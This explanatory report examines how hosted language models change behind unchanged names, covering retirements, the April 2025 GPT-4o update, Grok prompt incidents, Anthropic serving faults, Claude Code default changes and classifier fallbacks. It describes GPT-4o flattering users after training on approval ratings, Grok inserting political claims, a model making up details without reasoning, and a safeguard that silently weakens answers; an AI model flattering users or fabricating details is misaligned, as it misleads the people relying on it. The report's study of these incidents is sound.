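OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, such as chat and coding versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On October 14, 2026, the company gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. The announcement gives no safety or compliance reason, and these look like generally available models, so the notice appears to fall short of OpenAI's policy. A customer complained about this on the developer forum two weeks later.

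Retirement records can also conflict. In August 2026, OpenAI listed the speech snapshot gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 as having shut down in July. By November, its list showed the snapshot as still usable until January 2027.

OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT and the API on different schedules. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, about two weeks later, with no change to the API at that time. In May 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for one model and 90 days' notice for another. A study of GPT-4o in ChatGPT could therefore become impossible to repeat almost a year before the API snapshots were removed, and those snapshots may not have been the same model as the one in ChatGPT.

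Services handle requests for a retired model differently. OpenAI's API stops accepting them, so a tester at least knows that the model can no longer be measured. Other services send the requests to a successor. ChatGPT continued existing GPT-5.1 conversations on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 after March 11, 2026, and the hosting company Groq automatically moves requests for older Llama models to newer ones. An automated test that ran through such a change would still produce a score, but for a different model.

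Sometimes another host keeps a snapshot running after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku until September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API in April. This gives testers more time, although the host's serving software and filters may differ from the developer's.

The best time to compare two snapshots is while both are running. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old model and its replacement before switching. A laboratory can use the same overlap to test both snapshots in the same week with the same questions, harness and scoring program. Once the old snapshot is gone, the laboratory can only compare a new score with a published one, and any difference may come from the prompt or the scoring instead of the model.

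After a model is withdrawn, researchers can still rescore its archived answers by a different rule, but they can't find out how it would have answered a new question. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum was looking for other people's saved outputs from the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, which had been unavailable for two years.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of changes in a hosted model. It compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks: recognising prime numbers, counting "happy" numbers, answering sensitive questions, answering opinion surveys, combining facts from several sources, writing code, answering medical licence questions and solving visual puzzles. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1 and kept the default system prompt.

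Both models improved at some tasks and got worse at others. In June, GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions and opinion survey questions, but was better at combining facts. GPT-3.5 became worse at combining facts and much better at recognising primes. Most of the publicity was about GPT-4's apparent sharp decline at recognising primes, and the finding that less of its code would run.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected to both findings. The first version of the study asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "composite" would get zero, without either doing any mathematics. For code, the study counted only answers that would run exactly as returned. The June models tended to add formatting marks around the code, so correct programs could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded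 that the models' behaviour had changed, but that the study had not shown a loss of capability.

Readers can check the first objection against the revised version of the study, in which Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. But the June version called nearly every number composite, including 488 of the 500 primes, so it would have scored about 2% on primes alone. Testing only primes, as the original study did, therefore made a real change look much larger.

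Most of the remaining fall comes from a change in how GPT-4 answered. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 usually wrote out its working, with an average of 638 characters per answer, and in June it wrote about four characters, enough for little more than "No". Chen and colleagues also ran the questions without asking for steps. The table compares accuracy in percent on both mathematical tasks. For happy numbers, the last two columns come from subtracting the reported gain from asking for steps, or adding back the reported loss. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

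| Task and model | March, steps requested | June, steps requested | March, no steps requested | June, no steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, GPT-4 | 84.0 | 51.1 | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Primes, GPT-3.5 | 49.6 | 76.2 | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | 83.6 | 35.2 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-3.5 | 30.6 | 48.2 | 32.2 | 27.6 |

GPT-4's score on primes fell 33 points when the prompt requested steps, but only 9 when it did not. Without that request, the June version was slightly ahead on happy numbers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The June model may still have been able to work through the problems, but it no longer did so when the prompt requested steps. The study doesn't settle whether a different prompt would have recovered the old performance.

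GPT-3.5's improvement on primes has a similar explanation. In March, the model tended to write "No" and then reason to the correct conclusion that the number was prime, but the scoring counted the "No" as its answer. In June, it reasoned before answering.

The distinction between capability and behaviour would have mattered little to customers, though. If a company's program runs the model's code automatically, new formatting marks break the program just as bad code does. Chen and colleagues measured the changes that a user with a fixed prompt would see, and those changes were large. Their results are poor evidence that GPT-4 had become less able, though many people read them that way.

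The study also compared two versions that OpenAI had announced and offered under separate names, as Chauvin and colleagues point out in their review of earlier work. The change would have affected customers who used the alias gpt-4 when OpenAI moved it to the June snapshot, but not those who had pinned gpt-4-0314. Nothing in the study suggests that gpt-4-0314 itself ever changed.

Nobody can rerun the comparison through OpenAI's standard API today. OpenAI shut down the two GPT-3.5 snapshots in September 2024, the March GPT-4 snapshot in March 2026 and the June one in October 2026. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, so researchers can still score the code by a different rule, but they can no longer test the models on a new set of composite numbers.

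### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI announced at least six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025 without changing the model's name. In announcing the first, the company wrote that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not tell them exactly how the responses differed. The January 2025 update moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, so a test of GPT-4o's knowledge of recent events could give quite different results the day before the update and the day after.

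On April 25, 2025, OpenAI announced another update, listing better decisions about when to save memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to make the model more proactive in conversation. Users soon found that the model praised and agreed with them to an absurd degree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. On April 29, OpenAI announced that it had reverted the update because of "overly agreeable responses".

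In a follow-up article a few days later, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such ratings can reward flattery because people often like agreement. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

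OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and a small share of users seemed to like the new model in trials. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers. It based its decision on tests that did not measure sycophancy. The user trials were particularly unsuited to catching it because they measured approval, which flattery tends to win.

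OpenAI withdrew the update in two steps. Late on April 27, it changed the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a tester using "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could have received responses from the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. While each change was spreading across OpenAI's servers, two testers could have received responses from different versions at the same moment.

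The episode is among the best-documented changes behind an unchanged name, but nobody outside OpenAI can now measure how much the model changed. The three dated GPT-4o text snapshots on OpenAI's retirement lists are all from 2024. Outsiders have screenshots and saved conversations, which overrepresent the most absurd answers.

A less famous case followed in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini after less than a week. OpenAI had intended the snapshot to improve the length of answers. This time automated monitoring caught the problem, an increase in flagged content. But in its release notes, OpenAI first mentioned the snapshot when it announced the withdrawal. If the monitoring had found nothing, users might never have learned of the change.

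### Changed instructions in Grok

A provider can change a chatbot's behaviour just as abruptly without replacing the weights. The clearest examples are three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and in July it praised Hitler. As Chauvin and colleagues recount, the developer, xAI, blamed the first two changes on employees acting without authorisation and the third on a faulty update.

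A change of instructions is quicker to make than a new snapshot, because it needs no training and one employee may be able to do it alone. It also does not necessarily affect API customers who use their own system prompts. A laboratory that tested Grok's weights through the API during the May incident could have got ordinary results while users on X were getting replies about South Africa.

Providers can announce changes to a model's instructions, just as they announce new models. OpenAI did so on January 22, 2026, when it edited the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make the model more conversational. According to xAI, the first two Grok incidents involved changes that bypassed its own procedures, so a promise to publish every approved change would not have warned anyone.

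### Evidence that pinned snapshots change

The evidence of change is strong for aliases and chat applications, because most of it comes from the providers. They publish the dates of updates and sometimes the names of the old and new snapshots. They seldom publish the size of the effect, and a tester cannot tell from a note that answers are now "more natural" whether a benchmark score will move by zero points or ten.

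There is much less evidence of change in pinned snapshots of closed models, whose weights the developer has not published. Abraham and Bucknall write that they have evidence against the assumption that a snapshot behaves the same way for as long as its name is in use. They cite documented changes to which model an alias points to, one hosting company's disclosure of the number formats it uses, and another's practice of identifying each deployment by a code computed from its contents. The first concerns names that were never fixed, and the other two show that hosts could document their deployments better. None of this shows that a pinned closed model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that, for such models, outsiders cannot directly tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the model or from the software around it.

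Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and suspected 37 changes. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is modest evidence that OpenAI kept its promise on those endpoints during that period. It does not extend to GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return the logprobs that the method needs.

Users often complain that a model has changed, but their complaints prove very little. In November 2026, a customer reported on OpenAI's forum that a model had changed automatically although the customer's configuration had not. The customer may have been using an alias, OpenAI may have altered the serving software, or the answers may have varied as they do on any busy server. To narrow this down, the customer would need the exact model name and a set of repeated answers from before the suspected change, but few people save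 these before they notice a problem.

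## Faults and changed defaults around unchanged weights

Users' complaints that a model has changed sometimes reflect a real change in the service. Anthropic investigated two waves of complaints about its Claude models, in 2025 and 2026, and both times found problems in the software around the models, whose weights had stayed the same. The company published a detailed account of each case.

### Serving faults in August and September 2025

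Anthropic offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needs its own optimisations. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users should get answers of the same quality from all of them. In August 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of some users' answers.

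The first fault began on August 5, when the router started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming feature, a one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in load balancing sent many more short requests to these servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

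About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This share is far higher than the initial error rate of 0.8% because coding agent users send many messages. If the router had treated every message independently, a user who sent 45 messages at that rate would have had about a 30% chance of hitting the fault. But the routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to return to the server that had handled the first one. Some users therefore got a long run of worse answers while others noticed nothing. The experiences of two laboratories running the same benchmark on August 31 could have differed just as much.

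The second fault came from a configuration error on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. From August 25, the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It did not affect customers of Bedrock or Vertex AI.

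The third fault, also confined to Anthropic's own API, began on August 25 or 26 (the account gives both dates), when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected the small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Opus 3, where user reports fitted the pattern. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there as a precaution.

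### How the most probable token disappeared

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. A mismatch between number formats caused the error.

1. The model computed the token probabilities in BF16, the coarse 16-bit format.
2. The TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. XLA, the compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, could save time by converting some operations to 32 bits, and a default setting allowed it to do so.
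3. Operations that should have agreed on the highest probability now ran at different precisions. To take a simplified case with invented numbers, one operation might record the maximum as 0.4012 in 32 bits while another held the same token at 0.4004, the nearest BF16 value. If the second operation looked for a token that reached 0.4012, the best token would fail the test.
4. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration entirely.

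Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero but left the mismatch in place. In August 2025 its engineers traced the cause and rewrote the token-choosing code to remove it. They then took out the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary but had also been accidentally hiding a second bug.

This bug was in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so each of several chips holds part of the list of probabilities, and sorting the whole list exactly means moving data between them. The full list is seldom needed, because Anthropic's software normally uses top-p sampling, which draws from only the most probable tokens, enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. An approximation that misses a few of the least likely tokens therefore does little harm. But for certain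 batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token, even when it was far ahead of the others. Ordinary rounding changes a word only when two candidates are nearly tied.

Batch size depends on other people's traffic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so trying to investigate it could make it disappear.

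The repair changed the service again. Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which had become faster, and moved some more operations to 32 bits. It warned that tokens close to the top-p threshold might now fall on the other side of it, and that a few users might need to adjust their settings. A tester who measured Haiku 3.5 on Anthropic's TPUs in July, in the last days of August and after the final repair would have used three versions of the token-choosing code with the same weights.

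### Changed defaults in Claude Code in March and April 2026

The complaints of spring 2026 were caused by the harness rather than the serving stack. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code that also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the program and later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on the default. After further complaints, the company restored high effort as the default on April 7.

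In the same account, Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. Nothing in the episode contradicts this if "models" means the weights. But the company knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers by default in exchange for speed, and the answers a coding tool's customers get depend on the default settings as well as the weights.

The second change, on March 26, was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour of inactivity. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each turn so that later steps can build on it. Anthropic intended to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made the program clear it again at every later turn and keep only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The model kept working with less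 and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. It believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, because the altered conversations no longer matched the copies its servers had stored for reuse at lower cost.

The third change came on April 16 with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordy model. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality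 Complaints* calls the result a 3% drop in quality, which is too general because the figure comes from a single evaluation and Anthropic does not say what it measured.

The table shows how the three changes combined for someone who used Opus 4.6 in an up-to-date copy of Claude Code and kept the default settings.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Bug erasing earlier reasoning | Length limits in the prompt |
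|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 3 | High | No | No |
| March 4 to 25 | Medium | No | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Yes | No |
| April 7 to 9 | High | Yes | No |
| April 10 to 15 | High | No | No |
| April 16 to 19 | High | No | Yes |
| From April 20 | High | No | No |

None of this affected the API. A laboratory that tested Opus 4.6 through the API with its own harness would have missed all three changes, because it would have set its own effort level, kept its own record of the conversation and written its own system prompt. Claude Code sent the medium effort level and the instruction to discard old reasoning as ordinary API settings, and any customer who sent the same settings would have got the same behaviour.

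The choice of connection had the opposite effect in 2025. Tests through Anthropic's API in late August could have been affected by all three serving faults, while tests through Bedrock could have been affected by only one, and that was unlikely.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the problems

Before deploying a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group of servers or users. In 2025 these checks missed faults partly because the faults were rare. If misrouted requests scored 20 points lower than others, the score on an evaluation spread evenly over all Sonnet 4 traffic would have fallen by 0.16 points at the initial error rate and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. No ordinary benchmark can detect the first drop, and even the second is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too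 heavily on noisy evaluations.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error will usually see the error message, correct the line and pass the test. The benchmark records a success, although a user watching the session would have seen a strange mistake and waited longer.

User reports were too confusing to fill the gap. Each fault affected different models on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. When complaints surged on August 29, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's routine load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, which made failing examples hard to find.

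In 2026, the main difficulty was that staff and customers used different software. Many employees used builds of Claude Code meant for testing new features. An unrelated experiment on internal servers made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried public builds. The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which few automated tests would cover. It was missed by human and automated code reviews and several layers of software tests, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause.

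The lower effort default was a different kind of failure, because Anthropic's tests did detect a small loss of capability, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Better evaluations would not have prevented this, except perhaps by showing that the loss was larger on long, difficult tasks than on average.

Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, to have more staff use the exact public build, and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately. It also plans to gradually release any change that could make answers worse.

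### What one set of logs revealed

Some customers had better records of the decline than any benchmark provided. InfoQ compares Anthropic's explanation with an analysis of 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions, which it credits to Stella Laurenzo. Claude wrote the full text from the logs, and benvanik (2026) posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. It covers 234,760 tool calls on four software projects between January 30 and April 1.

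Its most useful measure is the number of files the model read for each file it edited, since a careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing anything. This ratio was 6.6 in the two weeks to February 12, 2.8 over the next three weeks, and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits made to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then 33.7%. The method needs no answer key and records behaviour in the harness that customers use.

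The explanation is less certain than the measurements. The text attributes the decline to shorter reasoning, whose estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. It adds that Anthropic then made the reduction invisible by hiding the model's reasoning from users, in stages between March 5 and 12. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned. The logs show that shorter reasoning and hastier editing appeared at about the same time, but they don't establish that one caused the other or why the reasoning became shorter.

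InfoQ finds that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but those causes come too late to explain how the decline began. The first dates from March 4, by which time the ratio of reads to edits had been near its later level for more than two weeks. The reasoning bug was active only in the last week of the logs, and the length limits were introduced after the logs ended. Cherny offered an earlier candidate, Claude Code's switch to adaptive thinking on February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched. With adaptive thinking, the model decides how long to reason at each turn. The baseline for reasoning length ends on February 8, so later logs may differ from it in weights as well as settings.

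Adaptive thinking seems to have caused a separate problem. In another exchange, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions had requested high effort throughout. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This problem is not among the three in Anthropic's account, so the account may be incomplete.

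The user's logged work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across more projects, in March. Some of the counts are also partly circular. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" found 173 cases after March 8 and none before, but the user had built its phrase list from incidents where the model tried to stop early.

The analysis also includes a comparison by time of day, because many users suspect that providers reduce quality when demand is high. Anthropic had denied this in 2025. After March 8, estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours (485 characters) than during them (589), the opposite of what users suspected. The analysis still includes the claim that Anthropic was adjusting reasoning to load, based on large differences between individual hours. The logs are not enough to establish this, because the workload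 was changing and the most extreme hour had only 13 blocks of reasoning.

### Similar faults at OpenAI

OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults rather than one large one. Evaluations on each type of hardware gave slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. A bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format, also made some answers switch language mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's users had seen much the same symptom from an unrelated fault two months earlier, so the symptom alone does little to identify the cause.

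OpenAI found that Codex's results also got worse over long sessions. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and starts again from the summary, and each repetition of this step lowered performance. The text that describes the available tools had gained two extra line breaks, but OpenAI concluded that they had no effect.

During the investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn on new code for some users) and moved all internal use of Codex to the same set-up as customers. Roughly six months later, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the builds its staff used.

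On May 15, 2026, OpenAI began investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users" and applied a fix about eight hours later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). On August 14, GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about ten and a half hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged a routing fault that had sent about 3% of some subscribers' requests to a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini, as a user recounts in *August 26 Update* on the company's forum. This fault did change which weights produced the answers, though OpenAI had not intended it to.

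GPT-6.1 Sol had two incidents in October. The first, on October 13, affected Codex and ChatGPT's Work mode, according to Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026). For the second, on October 27, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) lists three affected parts of the API, including the one for large batch jobs. In the first minutes of both incidents, OpenAI gave no cause and did not say whether answers had become worse or only slower. A laboratory running a benchmark at the time would have had reason to repeat it, but no way to tell which answers were affected.

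### Platform, region, build and settings

Testers should record the platform, because the same model can have a fault on one service and not on another. The platform can also determine which weights a model name refers to. From August 6, 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to a new version in ChatGPT and to the July version in Codex and Work (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

Testers usually can't see which hardware handles a request, but they can note the region as a substitute. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, partly to serve customers in different parts of the world, so a request's location may affect which kind handles it. The provider can check the region against its own records, though the region alone doesn't identify the chip.

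The build matters for coding agents and other programs that customers install. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, so someone still running the previous version on April 12 could have encountered the bug two days after its official end date.

A report should give the actual value of each setting, because defaults change. The default effort for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code went from high to medium and back to high within five weeks. Since April 2026, Opus 4.7 has had an even higher default than Anthropic's other models of that time, so a comparison of two models at their defaults may also compare two amounts of reasoning. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code hands parts of a task to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, and that users can see this only in detailed logs. If so, a score for Opus in Claude Code may include some of Haiku's work.

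Several new sessions at different times give a better picture of the service than a single session, because with sticky routing, 500 questions in one session may all go to the same faulty server or all avoid it. A test of a coding agent should include long sessions and sessions that resume after a break, because some faults appear only in such sessions.

Evaluators can also run a fixed set of tasks through both the finished product and the API, with all API settings specified explicitly. If only the product gets worse, the likely cause is the harness or its defaults. If both get worse, the serving stack or the weights are more likely. In early April 2026, this comparison could have pointed to Claude Code while Anthropic was still looking for the cause.

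## Requests answered by another model or with reduced capability

Some services use a classifier to choose whether to let the model the customer named answer a request, use that model in a restricted form, or pass the request to a different model. Two testers using the same endpoint at the same time can therefore measure different systems under one model name if, for example, one asks about contract law and the other about viruses.

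### Routing in ChatGPT

GPT-5, as launched in ChatGPT in August 2025, combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty and whether the user had asked for careful thought. After a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions answered instead. A score for "GPT-5 in ChatGPT" therefore reflected a mixture of models, in proportions that depended on the questions.

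On September 2, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed the switches later that month and complained. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the routing applied to individual messages and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

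OpenAI made these switches to get more careful answers, so a switch isn't always a downgrade, but it can still ruin a test. A researcher studying how GPT-4o in ChatGPT responds to people in distress could have collected another model's answers to the very messages being studied, and would have had to ask after each message which model had answered.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. In a footnote to the launch announcement, Anthropic explains that they differ in their safeguards and that it gave them different names for this reason.

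Anthropic uses the name Mythos 5 somewhat loosely. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a page for API customers, describes Mythos 5 as having no safety classifiers. In the launch announcement, Anthropic lifts the safeguards only "in some areas". Security partners get a version without the cyber safeguards, while selected biologists were to get one without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. The announcement calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

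Fable 5's visible classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers). For the time being, most biology and chemistry requests would trigger them, including harmless ones. The cyber check has two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and their combined results determine whether the conversation is blocked.

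When a request was flagged in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the app notified the user. The API blocked flagged requests by default and returned a refusal with its category, though developers could opt in to an automatic fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always fell back and recorded the switch as an event in the session. The API returns this refusal as a successful response, not an error, so a test program that checks only for errors could record it as a wrong answer.

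The fallback model can change too. According to the system card, flagged questions from app users go to "the most recent Claude Opus model", which was Opus 4.8 at release. By that wording, a new Opus would change the answers these users get under the name Fable 5, even if Fable 5's own weights stay the same.

### What fallbacks do to a score

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a benchmark's questions fall back, and that the fallback model scores *d* points lower on those questions than the named model would have. Then

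$$\text{loss in total score} = f \times d$$

Suppose a model would correctly answer 80% of the questions on a 1,000-question test, and also 80% of the 50 questions that the service flags. If the service sends those 50 to a model that gets 60% of them right, it answers 30 correctly instead of 40, and the test score falls from 80% to 79%. On a test made up only of flagged questions, the score would fall from 80% to 60%. If the service refused flagged questions instead, and the tester marked refusals as failures, the score would fall to 76% on the first test and to zero on the second.

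A tester can learn very little from an average fallback rate, because the rate varies with the type of task. Anthropic put the rate for Fable 5 below 5% of sessions. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before launch, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its combined index and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. It recorded only 2% on a benchmark of office work. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted sessions rather than tasks, and science questions are less common in ordinary use than in academic benchmarks.

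Another testing company, Vals AI, scored the model both with the fallback answers included and with every fallback counted as a failure. The Fable 5 results come from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The results for the model's September successor come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In that test, flagged requests could go to either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. Scores are in percent.

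| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers counted | Fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (Vals AI's combined score) | 75.14 | 74.92 |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87 | 66.85 |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 85.02 | 79.03 |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90 | 10.69 |

In the second row, the score drops by 37.6 points when Opus's answers no longer count, so Opus must have answered more than a third of the questions correctly. A reader who saw only "Fable 5: 93%" would have credited Fable 5 with those answers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) states that the evaluation used the fallback and names GPQA among the benchmarks it affected most, but someone copying the score into a league table can easily leave out that note.

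On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. The two percentages correspond to 60 solved tasks in total and 28 solved by Fable 5.1 alone. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it finished alone (42%), while attempts that involved a fallback solved 32 of 195 (16%). The classifier determined which tasks went to a fallback, and those tasks may have been harder, so the 26-point gap doesn't show that the fallback models are that much worse.

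Anthropic's results allow a better estimate, because Anthropic could run the same benchmark on both configurations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, the classifiers intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on all the other attempts, the formula gives a loss of 3.7 ÷ 0.209, or about 18 points, on the flagged ones. That is far more than the 5.3 points separating Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark. Mythos 5's advantage may have been greatest on the flagged tasks, or Opus 4.8 may have done badly when it took over half-finished work. Some of the gap could also be chance, since Mythos 5's score is based on 445 attempts.

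The fraction of requests that fall back can change with the harness, even when the questions are the same. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code produced more refusals than Pi on most of the benchmarks. Each harness adds its own instructions and tool descriptions to the text given to the classifiers, which may explain the difference.

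### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 launched with one more safeguard, which worked differently. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the software for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. Here the service would neither refuse nor switch models. Fable 5 would answer, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The programmer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, which gives three examples of how this could work:

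- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user cannot see.
- **Steering vectors** are lists of numbers that the software adds to the model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of additional or selected weights to change the model's behaviour and leaves most of the original weights alone.

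The passage did not specify which of these Anthropic had deployed. In the revised system card, Anthropic describes the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Prompt changes and steering would have left the weights unchanged, so Anthropic could have kept its promise of fixed weights for each model ID while giving some customers a less capable model.

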